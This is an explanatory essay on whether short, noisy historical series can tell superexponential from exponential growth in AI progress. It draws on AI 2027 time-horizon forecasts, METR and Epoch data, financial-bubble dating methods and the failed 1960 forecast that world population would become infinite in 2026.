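# Can Historical Data Distinguish Superexponential from Exponential Growth in AI Progress?

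## Exponential growth, superexponential growth and blow-up in finite time

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often fit a curve to past values of some measure of progress, such as the computing power used to train AI models or the length of the tasks that the models can complete, and extend it to predict future values. The forecast depends heavily on the kind of curve. Under exponential growth, a quantity grows at a constant proportional rate, so it doubles at regular intervals and its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line. Under superexponential growth, the proportional rate rises, so doubling times shrink.

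Some models of AI progress contain a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which makes AI better still. In several of these models, growth speeds up so sharply that the curve becomes infinite at a definite date, the blow-up date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers expect the curve to fit only until some limit takes hold. The blow-up date still matters because such a curve predicts enormous growth shortly before it.

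### The growth equation

One equation covers both steady and accelerating growth. It goes back to a 1960 study of world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies it to the world economy:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the quantity, t is time and s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the proportional growth rate, s·y^B. This rate is proportional to y raised to the power B, and the exponent B is called the scale effect.

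If B is zero, the growth rate is s at every level of y. The solution is y = y₀·e^(st), where y₀ is the starting value, and the doubling time is constant at about 0.69/s. For example, a quantity growing at a continuous rate of 10% a year doubles about every seven years.

If B is above zero, the growth rate rises with the level. Solving the equation gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the time tc = y₀^(−B)/(sB). As y^(−B) shrinks to zero, y itself goes to infinity. Written in terms of the blow-up date, the solution is

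y = (sB(tc − t))^(−1/B)

In hyperbolic growth with B = 1, the quantity doubles whenever the time left before blow-up halves, so a series 64 years from its blow-up date doubles in 32 years, then in 16, then in 8.

The same solution implies that the time left before blow-up is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. A series growing at 5% a year has 20 years left if B is 1, and 200 years if B is 0.1. As B approaches 0, the time left grows without limit, which is why *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) treats exponential growth as the limiting case of hyperbolic growth when the feedback is zero.

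### Two series that start alike

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, came with a forecast of AI models' time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR defines time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time (the forecast used a stricter 80%). The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave weight to two possibilities, one in which the doubling time stays the same and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, works out what the second possibility implies. The two series below leave out the forecast's other adjustments.

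| Doublings | Time horizon | Months elapsed, constant doubling time | Months elapsed, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 hours | 13.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 262,144 hours | 90 | 39.5 |
| 50 | 281 trillion hours | 225 | 44.8 |

The series differ little after a year, but the last column never passes 45 months. The doubling times are 4.5, 4.05, 3.645 and so on, and the terms after the first add up to 0.9 times the whole sum. If the sum is S, then S = 4.5 + 0.9S, so S = 45. Each doubling takes a tenth of the time remaining before month 45, so infinitely many doublings fit in before then. After that point the formula breaks down, and for 2030 it returns a complex number.

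The rule "each doubling takes 10% less time" describes hyperbolic growth. In the growth equation, every doubling multiplies the time remaining until blow-up by 2^(−B), which equals 0.9 when B is about 0.15.

As titotal points out, the time to blow-up is the initial doubling time divided by the fraction lost per doubling, so it does not depend on the starting level. A series that began at a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes, with the same doubling time, would become infinite in the same month. The date is sensitive to the fraction lost, falling after 90 months at 5% per doubling and after 22.5 months at 20%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes a similar sensitivity in the later AI Futures Model, where the parameter that governs superexponential growth in time horizon could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

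### Growth that speeds up without blowing up

Shrinking doubling times lead to a blow-up in finite time only if they shrink fast enough. Suppose successive doublings take 4.5 months, 4.5/2 months, 4.5/3 months and so on. These times fall towards zero, but their sum (a multiple of the harmonic series) grows past any limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. Its growth closely follows a double exponential, a curve whose logarithm grows exponentially. For example, a quantity that starts at 10 and squares itself every year follows a double exponential, reaching 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three.

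A series that never blows up can be far ahead of one that does until shortly before the blow-up. By month 44, the series with harmonic doubling times has doubled about 9,900 times, while the hyperbolic series from the table has doubled 36 times and becomes infinite one month later. Very fast growth over an observed period is therefore not in itself evidence of a blow-up date.

Ord gives a general condition for blow-up in finite time. If dy/dt equals a positive function f(y), then y takes a time of dy/f(y) to grow by a small step dy, so the time it takes to grow from y₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(y) over that range. The curve blows up in finite time exactly when this integral is finite. The integral is finite for f(y) = y^(1+B) with B above zero. It is infinite for f(y) = y·log(y), which produces the double exponential, even though the growth rate rises without limit. Every superexponential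 curve within the growth equation has a blow-up date only because the equation restricts f to powers of y.

Ord considers growth at a rate of y·log(y) a real possibility for AI. It would arise if y were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because of weak spillovers between researchers' work. He also warns that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks explosive, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the quantity follows roughly e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

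Real feedback proceeds in steps, which is another obstacle to blow-up. A company has to build an AI model before that model can help build the next, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some positive minimum, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. For example, the rule f(y) = y² gives hyperbolic growth when y changes continuously, but only double exponential growth when y changes in steps of fixed length.

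In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of an intelligence explosion, growth can blow up in finite time because each step is shorter than the last. Computers double in speed in two years, and the digital researchers running on them then work twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that growth would move from a slow exponential through a superexponential period to a faster exponential, and eventually level off.

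### Why feedback suggests a scale effect above zero

The case for B above zero starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same discovery, whereas one farmer's use of a field keeps others off it. A larger population has more people to make discoveries, each discovery can raise everyone's output, and higher output supports more people and more research. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) illustrates this loop with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, as adding a second copy of the economy would, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, so output rises by a factor of 3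 × 3, to 36. One more round would take it to 1,764. If technology is held fixed, output instead grows exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8.

Standard growth models avoid the explosion by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate that nothing inside the model can change. Robert Solow, whose work in the 1950s set the pattern for these models, was wary of dropping this assumption, and joked about theories in which a quantity would "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Roodman finds the assumption implausible because it implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves.

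In the AI version of the loop, AI systems take the place of the growing population of researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate this loop, in which better AI supplies more research labour and that labour improves AI software. Ord sets out the algebra behind models of this type. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the stock of computing power, the amount of AI labour is C·A, and research improves A at a rate proportional to (C·A)^λ·A^(1−β). The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With C held constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), which is the growth equation with B = λ − β.

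So the loop alone does not determine the sign of B. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, B is 0.2 and the model blows up. If λ is still 0.6 but β is 0.8, B is −0.2 and growth is slower than exponential, even though better AI still produces better AI.

Acceleration also doesn't require feedback. For example, a total might consist of a large part that doubles every four years and a small part that doubles every year, with neither affecting the other. The total's growth rate rises as the faster-growing part becomes a larger share of it, then levels off at that part's rate.

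### The label depends on the scale

A growth rate is a change divided by a level, so it is meaningful only on a scale with a natural zero, such as a count of people, dollars or computing operations. Time horizon also has a natural zero because it is measured in units of time, and a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon whatever the unit. However, doubling a model's time horizon does not necessarily mean doubling its capability.

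Percentage scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) have a zero, but they cannot pass 100, and that ceiling distorts the shape of progress. A system that fails once in ten tasks, then once in a hundred, then once in a thousand scores 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Its score levels off even though the average number of tasks between failures grows tenfold each time. If the system stopped failing altogether, that average would become infinite, while its score would only reach 100%. Ord makes the same point about time horizon. An infinite horizon would mean that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, however long they were, but it would not show how well the system did on other kinds of task.

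Other measures have no natural zero. Elo ratings, which rank chess players, are logarithms of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord observes that it is unclear whether steady gains in Elo or exponential gains in odds better describe progress in computer chess.

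The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine results from many benchmarks on a single scale, raises the same difficulty. It rests on a formula from educational testing in which a model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding the same number to every C and D would leave the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The step between them is a 15% rise on this scale, but the same improvement would be a 67% rise if Epoch AI had set the two models at 30 and 50.

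Epoch AI intends equal steps on the index to be equally impressive, but warns that other things people care about may not increase linearly with it. When the index launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship held, the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the best models since September 2024 would be linear growth on the index but exponential growth in the time horizon, at nearly three doublings a year.

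Taking logarithms changes a curve's label in the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits its curves to the logarithm of time horizon, so its "linear" curve means that the time horizon itself, measured in minutes, grows exponentially, and its "exponential" curve means that it grows double-exponentially. Taking logarithms doesn't change a blow-up date, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite also becomes infinite on the same date. The date disappears only on a scale with a maximum value.

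### Three separate questions

Arguments about AI growth often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

- **Has growth sped up?** A comparison of earlier and later doubling times, on a stated scale, can answer this.
- **Is feedback the cause?** A rising growth rate is consistent with feedback but also with a switch to a faster exponential, so the answer needs evidence about the loop itself, such as the sizes of λ and β.
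- **Do the data locate a blow-up date?** This requires a value for B and a reason to think that the growth equation goes on holding beyond the last observation. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the form of f(y), measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, but several curves fitted each of them well, so the data did not establish which curve the growth follows.

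## What a short, noisy series can reveal about its shape

To tell superexponential from exponential growth, an analyst has to measure the curvature of a series' logarithm and check that it exceeds what noise alone would produce. Epidemiologists read outbreaks in a similar way. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* treats a curve that bends downward on a logarithmic scale as a sign of slower-than-exponential growth. Curvature is hard to measure in AI data because most series contain few points and cover few years.

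### The precision of a curvature estimate

The simplest curve with a bend in it is a quadratic:

ln y = a + bt + ct²

The growth rate at time t is b + 2ct. If c is zero, growth is exponential. If c is positive, the growth rate rises by 2c every year.

How precisely the data determine c follows from a short calculation. Let u be time measured from the middle of the window, and let q be u² minus its average over all the points. The least-squares estimate of c is the sum of q·ln y divided by the sum of q². If each value of ln y carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the variance of the estimate is σ² divided by the sum of q². When many points are spread evenly over T years, u² averages T²/12 and u⁴ averages T⁴/80, so q² averages T⁴/80 − T⁴/144, which is T⁴/180. With n points, therefore,

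variance of c ≈ 180σ²/(nT⁴)

Gould's *Analytic Study of Grid Star and Reference Star Selection* gives an equivalent formula for the error in a star's measured acceleration across the sky. Doubling the number of points halves the variance, while spreading the same number of points over twice as many years divides it by 16.

For a small number n of points spaced h years apart, the exact variance of the estimate of c is 180σ²/(h⁴n(n²−1)(n²−4)). For example, if 12 AI models are released at even intervals over three years, with an average doubling time of four months and σ = 0.4, a typical model lies above or below the trend by a factor of about 1.5, and the standard error of c is 0.147.

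A conventional 5% significance test would detect a true curvature of 2.8 standard errors about four times in five, which is a common standard for reliable detection. Here, that curvature is a c of 0.41, which means the growth rate would have to rise about fourfold within the three years. The table shows how much the doubling time would have to fall, and how that requirement changes with more models or more years.

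| Illustrative series | Standard error of c | Smallest fall in doubling time that the test reliably detects |
|---|---|---|
| 12 models over 3 years | 0.147 | 9.9 months to 2.5 months |
| 48 models over 3 years | 0.083 | 6.0 months to 3.0 months |
| 23 models over 6 years | 0.029 | 5.2 months to 3.2 months |

Doubling the window at the same spacing cuts the error about fivefold, while quadrupling the number of models within three years cuts it by less than half. In the shortest series, a steady fall in the doubling time from seven months to four would pass the test only about one time in six. Failing to find acceleration in such a series is therefore weak evidence that growth is exponential. These figures assume that the analyst knows σ. If the analyst has to estimate σ from the same 12 points, the test is somewhat harder to pass.

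### Why the blow-up date is harder to estimate

With perfect data, the scale effect B would be the slope of a plot of the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of y. The blow-up date would follow from B and the current growth rate. Statisticians call a parameter structurally identifiable if error-free data would determine it, and practically identifiable if noisy data determine it well enough to be useful.

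*Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues, 2025) examined both properties for six epidemic models. All six were structurally identifiable, and the estimates were robust to simulated noise, although sensitivity varied with the model and the dataset. One of the models is the growth equation with B between −1 and 0. Growth in that range is at most exponential, so the result doesn't show how well data can locate a blow-up.

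A blow-up date can have one kind of identifiability without the other. Suppose again that a series doubles nine times in three years. Each row of the table below describes a curve that does exactly that.

| Blow-up date, in years after the last point | Scale effect B | Doublings in the first 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 4.2 |
| Never | 0 | 4.5 |

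A strong scale effect with an early blow-up date produces almost the same historical curve as a weak scale effect with a late one. The curves that blow up after three years and after ten years differ by at most a factor of 1.4 within the window. This is less than the typical error of a single model, which is a factor of about 1.5 (0.4 in natural logarithms).

The blow-up date is also much more sensitive to error than the curvature is. Near the middle of the window, a hyperbolic curve with growth rate g has curvature c = g/(2τ), where τ is the time from the middle of the window to the blow-up. Rearranging gives τ = g/(2c), which puts the estimate of c in the denominator. If the estimate from the 12 models were c = 0.32, just enough to pass the 5% test, the implied blow-up date would be 21 months after the last model. The usual 95% range for c would put the date anywhere from about three months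 to about 31 years after that model. When the range for c includes zero, the date has no upper limit.

Even these figures are based on the assumption that the curve is hyperbolic. A curve whose logarithm is quadratic in time is finite at every date, but over the three years it can stay within about 6% of the hyperbolic curve with B = 0.11. With the same noise, telling the two apart reliably would require data on several thousand models from those three years.

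In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted hyperbolic curves directly to about 2,000 years of world population and output data. They called the fits "highly degenerate" because many different solutions had errors within a few percent of one another. When they fixed the blow-up date for population at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, later dates fit the recent data better and the early data worse. When they left the date free, the fit gave 2078 and an exponent corresponding to B of about 0.53. The 1960 study that introduced the equation had put the date at 2026.

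### Attempts to date the end of financial bubbles

The most thorough tests of whether a fit can locate a critical time, tc, come from stock markets. In one model of a bubble, rising prices attract buyers who imitate one another, which drives prices up faster still. The logarithm of the price at time t is a constant minus a multiple of (tc − t)^m, plus oscillations that grow more frequent as t approaches tc. Since m lies between 0 and 1, the price stays finite at tc but its growth rate becomes infinite. The bubble ends at tc, with or without a crash. This formula, called a log-periodic power law, has seven parameters.

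Brée, Challet and Peirano argue in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* that tc is a "sloppy" parameter, meaning that it can change a great deal with little effect on the fit if other parameters change with it. They fitted the formula to the 834 days before the 1987 crash of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index and measured how steeply the error rose in each direction away from the best fit. The steepest direction was at least nine orders of magnitude steeper than the flattest.

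They then generated 1,000 artificial series from the formula, adding noise that persisted from day to day, as it does in real prices. The average estimate of tc settled on the true date about 60 trading days beforehand. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half the time remaining, so the 95% range ran from the present day to twice the time remaining. Brée and colleagues had chosen the 1987 crash because the formula fitted it better than others. When they fitted real data with only the accelerating part of the formula, without the oscillations, tc became slightly less precise, so the oscillations were not causing the imprecision.

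Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, replied that sloppiness is real but manageable. They recommend searching broadly for good solutions before fine-tuning them, and fitting many windows instead of one. In their test, they generated 240 days of artificial prices with a true tc at day 300, 200 times for each of two kinds of noise. The estimates averaged day 296 with a standard deviation of about 20 days, which is a third of the 60 days between the end of the data and the true tc.

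A third is better than a half, but Sornette and colleagues did not include persistent noise in this test, although they accept evidence that real prices have it. Both teams also fitted the same formula they had used to generate their data, and real markets may not follow that formula. Both had hundreds of daily prices, whereas an AI series might have a dozen points.

Later work from Sornette's group confirms that the end of a bubble, tc, is hard to date in advance. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, computed a range for tc that allows for uncertainty in the other parameters. In artificial data with weak noise, they could not identify tc 192 or 161 days beforehand, partly because they searched only 150 days ahead. The estimates began to agree 131 days beforehand, at first only when the data window was longer than about 300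 days. In real markets, windows of different lengths tended to give different dates, which Filimonov and colleagues say is because the formula is only an approximation. Demos, Zhang and Sornette (2015), in *Birth or Burst of Financial Bubbles*, found in four historical bubbles and many artificial ones that the data constrain a bubble's beginning much better than its end.

One forecast on a much longer time scale has hardly changed with new data. Johansen and Sornette estimated a critical time of 2052 ± 10 years for the US stock market. Grobys (2023), in *A finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the US equity market*, fitted the log-periodic formula to the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2022 and obtained June 2050, with a 95% range from December 2043 to December 2050. The estimates are close, but both use the same formula. When Johansen and Sornette used a power law without oscillations, they obtained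 2067 and 2068 for two US indexes. Changing the formula therefore moved the date by about 15 years, roughly twice the width of Grobys's range.

### Acceleration without feedback

Even a precise measurement of positive curvature would not show that feedback caused it, because a sum of independent exponentials with different growth rates always accelerates too. The proof is short. If gᵢ is the constant growth rate of each part and wᵢ is its share of the total, the growth rate of the total is the weighted average g = Σwᵢgᵢ. A part that grows faster than average gains share, at the rate wᵢ(gᵢ − g). The growth rate of the total therefore changes at the rate

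dg/dt = Σwᵢgᵢ(gᵢ − g) = Σwᵢ(gᵢ − g)²

The second step works because Σwᵢ(gᵢ − g) is zero. The last expression is the variance of the growth rates, weighted by share. Unless all the rates are equal, this variance is positive and the logarithm of the total curves upwards.

If one part of a total doubles every 12 months and another doubles every three months, and the two are equal at the midpoint of a three-year window, the total's doubling time falls from 10.7 months to 3.1 months over the window, even though each part grows at a constant rate. The acceleration eventually fades, but a short series may end before then. The economist Robin Hanson has described world output as a succession of exponential growth modes, which would also produce this kind of acceleration.

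Successive S-curves can have the same effect. A technology often improves quickly at first and then levels off as it approaches its limits. If a new technology takes over before the old one stalls, and each improves faster than the last, the best available performance can accelerate for as long as the succession lasts. This can happen even if no technology helps produce the next. If new technologies stop arriving, growth slows, even though a curve fitted to the earlier record would predict further acceleration.

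An S-curve is also hard to recognise from its early part. A logistic curve, the standard S-curve, follows an exponential closely at first and then falls below it. The fraction by which it falls short equals the fraction of its ceiling it has reached, so at a third of its ceiling it is a third below the exponential. That is a gap of 0.4 in natural logarithms, which is no larger than the noise in the example of 12 models.

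S-curves fitted to METR's time horizon data can place the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at very different dates. METR's own fits had put it far in the future, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve and found that the inflection point had already passed. They also propose a model with separate base and reasoning capabilities, each improving at its own rate. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reproduces METR's plot up to its last update in May 2026, and the plot still shows an exponential rise.

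### Errors that the precision formula leaves out

The precision formula assumes that the errors in each point are independent. METR's time horizons break this assumption because they all come from the same 228 tasks, which belong to 79 families of similar tasks. An unusual group of tasks can push the estimates for several models in the same direction.

METR's standard method assumes that the difficulty of a task for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian found in their reanalysis that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Even if AI ability rose at a steady pace, the time horizon would grow quickly through that range and then slow down, so the plotted trend would curve upwards and later downwards. Testing more models on the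 same tasks would not average out this distortion, because all the models share it.

Correlated errors also make a result look more certain than it is. In the example of 12 models, suppose neighbouring models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. The true standard error of c then rises from 0.147 to 0.184. But the usual calculation gives about 0.117, because the points lie closer to the fitted curve than they would if the errors were independent.

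Many AI series include only record-setting models, which introduces another bias. A model is more likely to set a record when its measurement error is favourable, and the bias grows with the number of candidates. If errors follow a normal distribution, the top score among two equally capable models will average 0.56 standard deviations above their true level, and the top score among 20 will average 1.87. With σ = 0.4, a rise from two candidates to 20 adds about 0.5 to the logarithm of the record, or three quarters of a doubling, with no change in capability. If the number of releases jumps late in the series, the record appears to accelerate.

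Analysts also often choose where to split or start a series after looking at it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They simulated AI progress, focused on the best models, and fitted two straight lines that met at whatever date suited the data best. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, then confirming them with other evidence.

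On real data, the same method placed a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the paper's twofold threshold. The size of the change is suggestive, but given the false alarms, the break needs support from evidence other than the fit.

### Tools for comparing curves

A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler curve that is a special case of it, so a good fit alone doesn't justify the extra flexibility. Information criteria therefore add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit, and the curve with the lower total is preferred. The penalty per parameter is 2 in the Akaike information criterion (AIC). In the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), it is the natural logarithm of the number of data points, or 2.48 for 12 points.

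With only 12 points, the AIC and BIC penalties for an extra parameter are too small to prevent frequent mistakes. If growth is truly exponential and the noise has to be estimated from the same points, AIC selects the quadratic about 23% of the time and BIC about 18%. A standard small-sample correction lowers the figure for AIC to about 7%, but the corrected version then misses a true curvature of two standard errors about half the time. Neither criterion helps much in deciding whether an accelerating curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The quadratic and the hyperbola have the same number of parameters and therefore the same penalty, so their ranking depends on differences in fit far smaller than the noise.

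Leave-one-out scores test a curve's predictions instead of penalizing its parameters. The analyst removes one point, fits the curve to the others, predicts the missing point and repeats this for every point. In a series of 12, ten of the missing points lie between others, so the score mostly measures interpolation, while forecasting requires extrapolation. Correlated errors also make a missing point easier to predict from its neighbours.

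Which data the analyst holds out also matters. Nguyen and Fithian used a related method, holding out a fifth of the data at a time, to show that their models predict success on tasks better than METR's standard approach. Those models don't use release dates, so their better score is not evidence about the shape of growth over time.

Expanding-window tests come closer to real forecasting. The analyst fits each curve to the early points, predicts the next one, adds it to the data and repeats. Epoch AI included a prediction test among its comparisons of capability trends. Early forecasts from a flexible curve are erratic, so a straight line can predict better even when growth is accelerating. In the example of 12 models, a quadratic fitted to the first six forecasts the seventh better than a straight line does, on average, only if c is above 0.88. That is twice the smallest curvature an analyst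 could reliably detect in the full series. By the twelfth model the threshold has fallen to 0.18, but only one forecast is left to score.

The strictest test is to publish forecasts before the outcome is known. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) set out to do this for financial bubbles, with releases about six months apart. It aimed to test whether anyone can identify a bubble before it ends and predict a range of dates for its end better than chance. It focused on moderate bubbles because great ones are too rare to provide a reliable test within an academic career.

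Economists look for bubbles with right-tailed unit-root tests, which relate each value of a series to the one before it through a multiplier ρ. Unlike ordinary unit-root tests, which check for ρ below 1, these check for ρ above 1. When the series is a logarithm, ρ = 1 describes steady exponential growth with random shocks that never fade. If ρ is above 1, the logarithm itself grows exponentially, as in a double exponential. The choice of scale is critical because on the original scale even exponential growth has ρ above 1 and would count as explosive.

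Such a test is poorly suited to a series of a dozen AI models. It is designed for evenly spaced observations, but companies release models irregularly, and estimates of ρ from short series tend to be too low. A positive result would indicate acceleration but would not show whether the curve is hyperbolic.

*Diagnostics of Rational Expectation Financial Bubbles with Stochastic Mean-Reverting Termination Times* (2009) converts each price into the critical time that it implies under the bubble model, then applies an ordinary unit-root test to these dates. If the model is right, the dates should hover around a stable value, so one condition for diagnosing a bubble is that the test rejects the possibility that they wander without returning. The same check would suit a forecast of a blow-up in AI progress, since a predicted date that moves later with every new AI model is evidence against the curve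 that produced it. With a dozen AI models, though, there would be only a handful of dates to compare, each with the wide error range of a blow-up estimate.

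## World population and the forecast of infinity in 2026

World population offers a rare test of a forecast of infinity, because the predicted date has passed. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. United Nations (UN) projections put the population on that date at about 8.3 billion. Until the early 1990s, however, the actual population was larger than the formula predicted.

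### The 1960 fit

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each extra fly lowers the growth rate and the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can escape this limit because they communicate. Cooperation turns a population into something like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population may play better, with more protection from hazards and better living conditions. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with the population N:

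growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

This is the growth equation with a scale effect B of 1/k, where a₀ and k are constants. (The economist Michael Kremer later built a model on a similar loop between population and technology.)

To estimate the constants, von Foerster and colleagues searched the literature for estimates of world population and dropped any that seemed to copy another. That left 24, running from the time of Christ to 1958. A least-squares fit gave

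N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent k of 0.99 makes B about 1.01. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was 7%, and the stated error on the date was ±5.5 years, which gives a range from spring 2021 to spring 2032. The exact day was a joke. As the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

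The paper also claimed that the date was stable. It said that with the same formula and the population evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster and colleagues expected their own date to be accurate to within about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point.

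That 4% measures the extrapolation in years, which makes it look much smaller than it was. Under the formula, the population doubled about five times between the year 1 and 1958, and it would have had to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years. The claim about past rulers also assumes the formula, but a ruler with a few rough population figures would have had no reason to prefer it to another curve.

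The close fit also depended on the estimates available in 1960. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, but the later estimates collected in *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014) average 214 million.

### The forecast against the record

The table compares the formula with UN estimates, which successive revisions have shifted by up to about 0.1 billion.

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Population relative to the formula |
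|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 11% below |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 71% below |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for the stated error on the date. If the blow-up came at the latest date in the range, spring 2032, and the other constants stayed the same, the formula would give about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the actual number.

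Critics attacked the formula well before it failed. *Science*, which had published the paper, printed two batches of letters about it in 1961. Demographers objected that the doubling time could never fall below nine months, the length of a pregnancy, according to a *Science* news article excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

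The objection about pregnancy was correct, but it didn't help in judging the forecast for the next few decades, because the formula's doubling time would not have fallen to nine months until 2025. Dorn's prediction fared worse, as James Serrin's 1975 letter to *Science*, "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?", found population ahead of the forecast. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 letter, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", reported the same result. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists both letters alongside the original exchange.

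*The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) reports that world population reached 5 billion on 11 July 1987, only 13 years after it reached 4 billion. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, but the historian Alan MacEachern says it first fell short in about 1993. In UN figures, population drops below the formula's prediction at about that time, at around 5.6 billion people.

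### Growth slowed long before the level fell behind

The mechanism behind the formula had already failed by the time of Umpleby's check. The formula requires the growth rate to rise as the population rises, but in the data that Johansen and Sornette used, growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, places the peak in the 1960s. In either case, the growth rate began to fall more than 20 years before the population fell below the curve.

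The dates at which the population passed each successive billion are enough to show the change, and they give a simple way to track the blow-up date. If B is 1, the reciprocal 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at blow-up. If the population grows from n billion to n + 1 billion in d years, the reciprocal falls by 1/(n(n + 1)) and has 1/(n + 1) left to fall. That is n times as much, so blow-up is n × d years away. For example, the growth from 2 to 3 billion took 33 years and ended in 1960, which puts blow-up 66 years later, in 2026.

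| Population growth | Period | Actual growth per year | Growth per year under the 1960 formula | Implied blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 billion | 1927–1960 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2026 |
| 3 to 4 billion | 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2016 |
| 4 to 5 billion | 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2039 |
| 5 to 6 billion | 1987–1999 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2059 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 1999–2011 | 1.3% | 4.6% | 2083 |
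| 7 to 8 billion | 2011–2022 | 1.2% | 10.6% | 2099 |

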